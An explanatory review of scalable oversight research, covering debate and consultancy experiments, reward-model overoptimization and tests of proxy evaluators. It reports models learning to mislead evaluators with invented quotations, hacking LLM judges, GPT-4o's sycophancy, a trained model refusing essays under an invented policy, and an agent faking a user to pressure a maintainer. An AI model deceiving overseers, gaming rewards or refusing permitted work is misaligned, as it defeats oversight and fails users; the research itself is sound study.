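Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their overseers. To test a method for this, researchers need overseers who can't check an answer alone, and someone else who can. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) suggests a way to get both. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without expert help. Once the non-experts are satisfied, experts check whether the results are reliable. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability is between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

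For example, people with no medical training could try to get sound medical advice from a model that has learned from both good research and nonsense. They might accept only advice that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable evidence. Clinicians would then judge the accepted advice.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They used answer keys instead of experts, and participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. One group answered specialized exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Another had only five minutes for each question from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words.

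| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. But participants saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn when to trust the model. Overseers of a more capable system would not get that feedback. Even when the participants' combined vote was as confident as the scale allowed, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the reading questions.

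The sample was small, with five people per task, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group for scoring too high alone (84% and 89%). This was reasonable because the design requires people who know less than the model. But both excluded people did better alone than the average participant did with the model's help, so the results are of little use for estimating how much a skilled overseer would benefit.

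### Debate and consultancy

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a less informed judge picks one. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant is right in 50% of cases.

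*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as judges. The judges saw a QuALITY question and two possible answers, but not the story it was about. The debaters could read the story and show the judges short, verified quotations. The 19 participants, mostly members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in some sessions.

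Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid QuALITY stories from the judges, but used both people and language models as judges. The main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. The human judges were 21 annotators who had passed a training and selection phase.

| Judges | Debaters | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
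|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| People (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| People (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The model judge and people both did best with debate, second best with consultancy and worst with no help. Debate improved on no help by 28 percentage points for both, but consultancy did so by 18 points for people and only 6 for the model. A researcher with only the model's results would therefore have estimated debate's advantage over consultancy at 22 points, when it was 10 for people. These comparisons are approximate, because people answered a different and smaller set of questions in the test without help.

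Human judges tended to be underconfident when judging debates, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. It sometimes remained more than 98% confident even when swapping the order of the answers reversed its verdict. Tests with model judges could therefore mislead overseers about how well it works to act only on confident verdicts.

People and models also seem to find different arguments persuasive. Khan and colleagues rated debaters by how often they convinced model judges. Versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 had very different ratings, but human judges were about equally accurate with either debater. Training a debater to persuade a model judge may therefore not have the same effect on how it persuades people.

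The results also depend on who plays the system under supervision. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 consultants defending the wrong answer misled judges only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. This helps explain why consultancy with GPT-4 worked as well as debate with GPT-4. A future system that is better at lying might mislead judges more often, as the human consultants did.

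### Tests without a hidden text

When an experiment hides a story from the judge, the judge lacks information. An overseer may instead have all the relevant information but not understand it. For example, a manager may be able to read every line of a program but not follow how it works. A verified quotation helps a judge who hasn't seen the story, but it may not help the manager, who can already read the whole program.

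*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used only models as judges. In three of its nine tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In the other six, which included math, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

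Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, as it had for people in the earlier experiments. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone, except for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. This benefit largely disappeared when nothing was hidden. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 improved with debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

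Much of the benefit in the hidden-story experiments may therefore come from the quotes. Khan and colleagues surveyed 16 of their human judges, and 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. Model judges were more accurate when they saw only the quotes than when they also saw the arguments. Giving the judge the whole text worked better than debate for every model that Kenton and colleagues tested, but a judge's lack of skill has no equally simple remedy.

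Some of these failures may be specific to model judges. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic problems in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The researchers suspect that models have had too little training in judging debates, and they recommend repeating the tests with human judges.

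They also consider consultancy a weak baseline, because real systems don't defend the wrong answer half the time. When they let the consultant choose its own answer on the hidden-text tasks, it was right 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would have been equally accurate. On those tasks, judges were more accurate with such a consultant than with a debate in which one side chose its answer. But they were much better at noticing when the chosen answer was wrong if a second model argued against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that real overseers often have to decide whether to accept a single model's answer. These overseers need to know whether a second model would help them catch enough wrong answers to make up for the correct ones it would lead them to reject.

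### Judges with opinions of their own

Real overseers often start with an opinion about the question they are judging, whereas few people have an opinion about a science fiction story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks filter aerosols less well than surgical ones. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, or one copy acted as a consultant.

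Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear for judges with mainstream views, but smaller and not statistically significant for skeptics. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time.

After debate, an ordinary AI judge was 69.8% accurate, almost the same as people. AI judges with personas designed to imitate people's backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. They may be better judges, but they are worse predictors of how accurate people would be.

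Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, made the most direct comparison of human and AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. No text was hidden from the judges. The study involved 507 people, about 90 of whom took part in the main debate test.

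| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Gemma became significantly worse. People improved significantly, but there were only about 90 judges, so their 58% accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. Another 127 people read debates before discussing them in groups, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63%. Both sets of people combined did better than chance after debate, but still chose the wrong statement about 40% of the time.

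The models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to gain. This makes them poor substitutes for people who don't know the answers, and newer models probably know even more. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. They cite similar results from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

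The researchers also tried to make the models more like people by instructing half of the judges to hold a correct general belief about the topic and the other half to hold a false one. With these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, fairly close to the results for people. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 barely changed. A researcher would have needed the human results to know which models' results to trust.

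Even the models with realistic averages may not have revised their answers the way people do. Gemini judges assigned the false belief were right 4% of the time before the debate and 20% afterward. Their prompt included instructions to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results may partly reflect how they balanced the two.

Human and model panels also behaved differently. With votes weighted by confidence, people's group accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% afterward, while voting brought no significant improvement for models. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, 26% of the copies that were right but outnumbered gave up their answer, while only 18% of those that were wrong and outnumbered switched to the right one. Panels of different models did not show this bias toward the wrong answer.

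### From test judges to real overseers

None of these experiments used specialists in the subject as judges. Experts often notice different problems in AI answers than lay people do, so they might also respond differently to a debate. They could benefit less because they already know more, or benefit more because they can follow a technical argument, and the results for lay judges don't show which is more likely.

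The questions were also unusually clear, because Khan and colleagues kept only those on which all the readers with unlimited time had agreed. The COVID-19 claims were controversial among the public, but researchers could check them against scientific papers. A regulator deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release, however, may face a question that experts dispute, or one that depends on how much risk the public should accept.

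Ambiguity seems to make debate less reliable. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 wrong verdicts on questions about common misconceptions. In six, the dishonest debater won by interpreting an ambiguous question in a way that suited the wrong answer. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters rated the official answer as fully arguable in 10% of cases. In those cases, judges had to guess what the question's author had meant. With a real request, the right interpretation depends on what the overseer wants to know and why.

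The researchers acknowledge most of these limits, but point out that a controlled test needs a known answer. Without one, they can't tell whether a judge has learned the truth or been fooled. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks that call for scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues argue that progress on a simplified problem is still progress on the general one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) similarly used math problems because checkable answers show when a model has learned to fool its judge.

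This is a good reason to use questions with known answers, but it doesn't justify the other simplifications. Researchers could keep the answers from the judges and still recruit experts to judge, show them all the evidence, and choose questions that other experts could settle only after long study. Such tests would cost more but be closer to the work of real overseers. They still wouldn't cover questions that no expert can settle. A commenter on Cotra's post thinks the main danger is that people can't evaluate results reliably, because developers may then end up with systems that look good to their supervisors without being good.

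## What happens when an AI system is trained to satisfy a proxy?

Training an AI system against a proxy often improves its outputs at first. If training goes on too long, the proxy's scores keep rising while true quality levels off or falls, because the system produces more and more outputs that the proxy overrates. Early stopping and fresh labels preserve much of the improvement, but no remedy tested so far removes the problem completely.

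### Why good agreement can disappear

Suppose the hospital's developers have their system write several drafts of each reply and send the one that the proxy scores highest. This is called best-of-n selection. The drafts' true quality, as the physician would judge it, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's score is the true quality plus an unrelated random error with the same standard deviation. Over all drafts, the proxy's average error is zero and its scores correlate with true quality at 0.71.

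| Number of drafts | Average proxy score of the chosen draft | Average true quality of the chosen draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The winning draft gets the highest proxy score partly because it is good and partly because the proxy overrates it. Here each accounts for half of the score. The proxy is still useful because true quality rises with the number of drafts, but the proxy score rises twice as much.

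A rare but serious blind spot in a proxy can do more damage than a small trial would suggest. Suppose the proxy judges 99% of drafts perfectly but gives its highest score to the 1% that contain an invented, reassuring test result. A trial on 50 random drafts would have a 60% chance of including none of these. But when the proxy picks the best of 100 drafts, it has a 63% chance of picking one with an invented result, and with 500 drafts the chance is 99%. Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it repeatedly adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely, so an invented result that scores well once will appear more often.

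These are examples of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Medicine has a similar problem, the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a marker of health but harms patients.

### The over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a system is optimized against a proxy. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its verdicts. The researchers then optimized a language model against each small reward model and had the gold model score the results. Two formulas fitted those scores well:

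best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement in the gold score over the original model. The distance d measures how far the system's answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gains. Researchers estimate α and β from the data, separately for each method and proxy.

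For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The distance d is the square root of this, so choosing the best of 16 answers gives a distance of 1.35, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives 2.43. The best-of-n formula for quality implies that quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning formula implies that quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. This second formula fails when d is very close to zero, where it implies infinitely fast improvement.

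Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. Random error like that in the table only slows the improvement, so it can't explain why quality eventually falls. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

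*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in systems trained directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the theory. In their model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

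σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence that training allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given request. Further optimization stops helping once K exceeds the logarithm. After that, more data helps, but only slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the limit by about 22%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a simplified version of this law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

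Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both took the proxy's training labels from the same model that measured true quality, so more labels always brought the proxy closer to its target. More labels from crowd workers would not bring a proxy closer to physicians' judgments on questions where the two groups disagree. The curves also don't show whether optimized answers would fool people.

### Wrong answers that convince people

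Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this directly on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. The 35 people who checked the answers had three minutes for each, far too little to read the whole passage. Ten students with programming experience checked the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

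The training signals were fairly ordinary. For question answering, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because the researchers had noticed that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. This seemed to be a good proxy, since its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the evaluators' correlation with each other, 0.63.

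The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers, on problems that both the original and the trained model got wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read, which forced evaluators to rely more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The original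 model's program for the same problem, also wrong, had passed 58%.

The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed proxies were the cause. The models were small and are now old, and evaluators with more time would probably have caught more mistakes. But although the models had never received feedback from these evaluators, answers that exploited the proxies' weaknesses also convinced them, probably because people share some of those weaknesses.

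### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that was trained partly on users' approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

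Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' positive feedback over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

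OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users then complained that the model had become obsequious. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users are arguably the target overseers of a chatbot, but a quick thumbs-up is only a proxy for what they will think of the advice later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when user tests look good. It planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to let some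 users try new models early and comment on them.

The episode shows that a test on real users can miss a problem if it only measures whether they like the answers. It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up reward, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

### Training against LLM judges

LLM judges can supply the reward when no program can check an answer. Researchers often study this with math problems because they can check the answers without relying on the judge.

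In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school math problems. Judges saw each solution but not the correct answer, and rewarded solutions they thought were right. The table shows the smallest model's results on new problems, before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
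| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Better judges were harder to fool, but even the best one did not clearly improve the model's accuracy. Training this model on the correct answers didn't clearly help either, so the judges are not the only reason it failed to improve. A somewhat larger model gained about 5 points from training on the correct answers but had no clear gain with any judge. The judges sometimes accepted very simple mistakes. In one solution, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

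Much more capable models can exploit a judge too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult math problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%, then fell while the judge's scores kept rising.

A judge that agrees closely with its target evaluator before a model is trained against it can still be a poor guide during that training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained several judges to imitate the larger model gpt-oss-120b, then trained other models against those judges. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers immediately had an agreement of 0.88 with gpt-oss-120b on a scale similar to kappa, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring had an agreement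 of 0.86. Models trained against the larger judge eventually produced answers that gpt-oss-120b scored poorly, while those trained against the smaller judge produced answers that it scored highly.

The researchers found a problem with the second result, which had looked like a success, when they read the answers. Asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, the trained model refused, invented a policy that banned writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them used this strategy. Revising the instructions to warn gpt-oss-120b about the strategy did not help.

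The strategy also worked on a different judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this small model's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed the small model above Gemini 2.5. The study didn't ask people to rate the answers, but someone who wanted an essay probably wouldn't be satisfied with an invented reason for not writing one. A second LLM judge is therefore a weak check, because it may make the same mistake as the first.

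Simpler errors can also distort training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

### Training with simulated users

Developers also train assistants in conversations with simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether the resulting improvements carry over to people. The researchers trained one assistant with a language model prompted to act as a user, and another with a simulator trained on real users' messages. People then compared both assistants with the original one.

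The first assistant earned higher rewards from its simulated user, but people preferred it to the original only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. People preferred the second assistant to the original 58.1% of the time and to the first assistant 57.3% of the time. The margins of error were about 4 points. Training with simulated users can therefore help real users, but the choice of simulator matters. The first assistant also failed to improve when the researchers tested it with simulators it had not trained with, so developers may be able to detect some of these problems before they recruit people.

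Other results are more favorable, but the evidence is weaker. In *UserRL* (2025), agents trained with simulated users tended to do better when real people replaced the simulated users. But the people were five computer science students who mostly checked the agents' questions and guesses against known answers, and the researchers call the test preliminary. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), every assistant trained with a simulator improved on a benchmark of real users' requests. The scores came from a checklist, however, so users might not notice the improvement.

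Simulators can themselves be trained against a proxy, with mixed results. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) gives examples of models that learned to exploit the LLM judge scoring their imitation of human conversation. In a sample of 50 conversations, even the best judge's scores correlated with people's at only 0.34 and 0.35 on two of four qualities. But *HumanLM* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a simulator to infer users' beliefs and emotions as well as imitate their replies. In a study with 111 participants, this simulator scored highest for similarity to real users' responses and for seeming human.

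### Ways to preserve the gains

Limited training against a flawed proxy can be worthwhile. At its peak, the Gemini model trained against the weaker judge had made more than half of the improvement that training on the correct answers produced. Knowing when to stop is difficult because developers who need an LLM judge usually have no correct answers that would reveal the peak. A common precaution is to penalize the system for moving too far from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, and Liu and colleagues found that it did not prevent the problem.

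Developers can also collect new labels on the system's latest answers and retrain the reward model. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of βd log k over a single round. Going from one round to two should therefore help as much as going from two to four. The prediction assumes α and β stay the same in every round.

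*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining, with a larger reward model in place of human labelers. Over-optimization generally decreased from round to round, and keeping the labels from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the newest. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. A calibration needs repeated audits during training for the same reason that a reward model needs fresh labels.

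Combining several proxies helps when they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) made an early case for this using simulated labels. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preference labels and found that ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not prevent several real examples of it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single one, but accuracy on math problems eventually fell while the reward kept rising.

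Another approach is to train a critic that points out mistakes to the judge. In the Google DeepMind study, this raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. But the critic could exploit the judge too. Without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticism and won almost every time. The researchers therefore limited it to 150 words, which sometimes left too little room for a clear explanation.

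Researchers disagree about how well such measures will work on more capable systems. Gao and colleagues considered their own models too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a model with only 8 billion parameters produced the invented policies, although nothing suggests it was deliberately trying to deceive the judge.

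*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training on human feedback, warned in November 2026 that this kind of training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. One of his examples was a Claude agent that created a fake user to pressure a software maintainer during a safety test, though that incident alone doesn't show that a flawed reward caused the behavior. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a summary of his views, he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

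## How can a proxy be tested before anyone relies on it?

Developers should test a proxy on the decision they will use it for, comparing its judgments with the target overseers' verdicts on cases they didn't use to build it. A high correlation with those verdicts is not enough, because a change to an AI system can raise the proxy's scores while the outputs get worse. A small panel of experts can show that a proxy usually agrees with them, but finding rare errors takes larger or better targeted samples.

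### What clinical trials require of a surrogate

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A trial may need many years to show whether a heart drug prevents deaths, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. They call this a surrogate endpoint.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate endpoint can replace the true outcome. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of such methods, he required that a test for an effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists the four criteria that follow from this. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, and let f(T | Z) be the distribution of T among patients given Z.

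- The treatment affects the true outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
- The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
- The true outcome depends on the surrogate: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
- The surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

In the hospital example, Z is the system that wrote a draft, S is the proxy's verdict and T is the physician's verdict. The last criterion then means that once we know the proxy's verdict, also knowing which system wrote the draft doesn't help us predict whether the physician will accept it.

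Few surrogates are likely to meet that standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers the criteria important in concept but of limited practical use. Checking them also requires data on the true outcome under both treatments, which researchers hoped to avoid collecting. A marker that meets the criteria for one drug may fail them for another, just as a proxy that worked for one AI system may fail on a newer one.

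Even a surrogate that meets all four criteria can mislead. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the criteria ignore causes shared by the surrogate and the outcome. This matters especially for LLM judges because, unlike high blood pressure, which can itself cause a stroke, a judge's score can't cause the physician to accept a draft if she never sees it. The judge and the physician agree only because they respond to features of the same draft. If a new system raises its scores by changing a feature that only the judge responds to, the physician will be no more likely to accept its drafts.

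### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the true outcome, even though a better surrogate normally goes with a better outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat. Patients with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart problems, and the drug reduced the arrhythmias, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

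The same thing can happen when developers compare two AI systems. In this example with invented numbers, systems A and B each draft 1,000 replies to patients, and both the proxy and the physician judge every reply.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the proxy accepts | 700 | 900 |
| Of these, the physician accepts | 630 (90%) | 675 (75%) |
| Drafts the proxy rejects | 300 | 100 |
| Of these, the physician accepts | 120 (40%) | 25 (25%) |
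| All drafts the physician accepts | 750 (75%) | 700 (70%) |

For both systems, the physician is much more likely to accept a draft if the proxy accepted it. The correlation between their verdicts is 0.53 for system A and 0.33 for system B. But the proxy's acceptance rate is 20 percentage points higher for system B than for system A, while the physician's is five points lower. A developer who had tested the proxy only on system A would expect the physician to accept 85% of system B's drafts (90% of the 900 the proxy accepted plus 40% of the 100 it rejected), but the physician accepts 70%.

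*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the paradox. Higher surrogate scores must go with better outcomes, the new treatment must not lower the scores, and among cases with the same score, outcomes must be at least as good under the new treatment as under the old one. The example meets the first two but not the third, because the physician accepts only 75% of the system B drafts that the proxy accepted, compared with 90% for system A. The third condition is easier to meet than Prentice's last criterion, since it allows the new system to be better than its scores suggest.

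Developers can check that condition only if the physician judges some of the new system's drafts. If she judges about 100 proxy-accepted drafts from each system, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 90% and 75%. They would need about 1,250 drafts from each system to have the same chance of detecting the five-point difference in overall acceptance directly.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarizes three ways the paradox can arise, identified by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele. All three could affect the hospital:

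- The treatment may do harm that the surrogate does not register. System B might invent test results that the proxy has no way to check.
- The surrogate and the outcome may share a cause. Simple questions might lead to short drafts that both the proxy and the physician like. If system B writes short answers to complicated questions too, the proxy may still like them, but the physician won't.
- The treatment may improve the surrogate in cases where that makes no difference. System B might score higher on many messages about appointments, where the physician would have accepted either draft, and slightly lower on a few messages about symptoms, where quality matters a great deal.

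A stronger correlation does not rule out any of these. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) shows that the surrogate paradox can occur even when the surrogate improves the outcome on average.

### The alternative annotator test

AI researchers usually ask the simpler question of whether a model can replace one of the people who label the data. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that a kappa or a correlation doesn't settle this, because nobody has agreed how high it needs to be. Their test gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three human annotators, preferably experts, and 50 to 100 randomly chosen cases.

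1. Leave out one expert. For each case, measure how close the model's verdict is to the verdicts of the remaining experts, and how close the left-out expert's verdict is to them. For labels, closeness is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same label. For scores, it depends on the typical distance from their scores.
2. Count wins. The model wins a case if it is at least as close to the remaining experts as the left-out expert is. The expert wins if the reverse is true, so both win when there is a tie.
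3. Compare the two shares of wins. The model beats the expert if its share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus an allowance, ε, for the cost of hiring people.
4. Repeat this for each expert, and adjust the significance tests for the number of comparisons.
5. Calculate the winning rate, ω, which is the share of experts the model beats. The model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Suppose three physicians give a draft 6, 7 and 9 out of 10, and the model gives it 7. When the physician who gave it 9 is left out, the remaining scores are 6 and 7. The model's score is closer to them than the omitted physician's is, so the model wins this case.

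The allowance has a large effect on the result. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more. With an ε of 0.2 and no ties, a model that is closer than the left-out expert on just over 40% of cases can pass a large enough test. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. They say researchers should also consider how much harm mistakes could do when they choose ε. For a hospital, that could justify an ε of zero, even though physicians are expensive.

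On eight of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with the recommended allowances. But a pass on a whole dataset can hide failures on parts of it. On images of skin lesions, the models judged color well but had trouble with shape, such as whether a lesion had an irregular border, and both matter in screening for melanoma.

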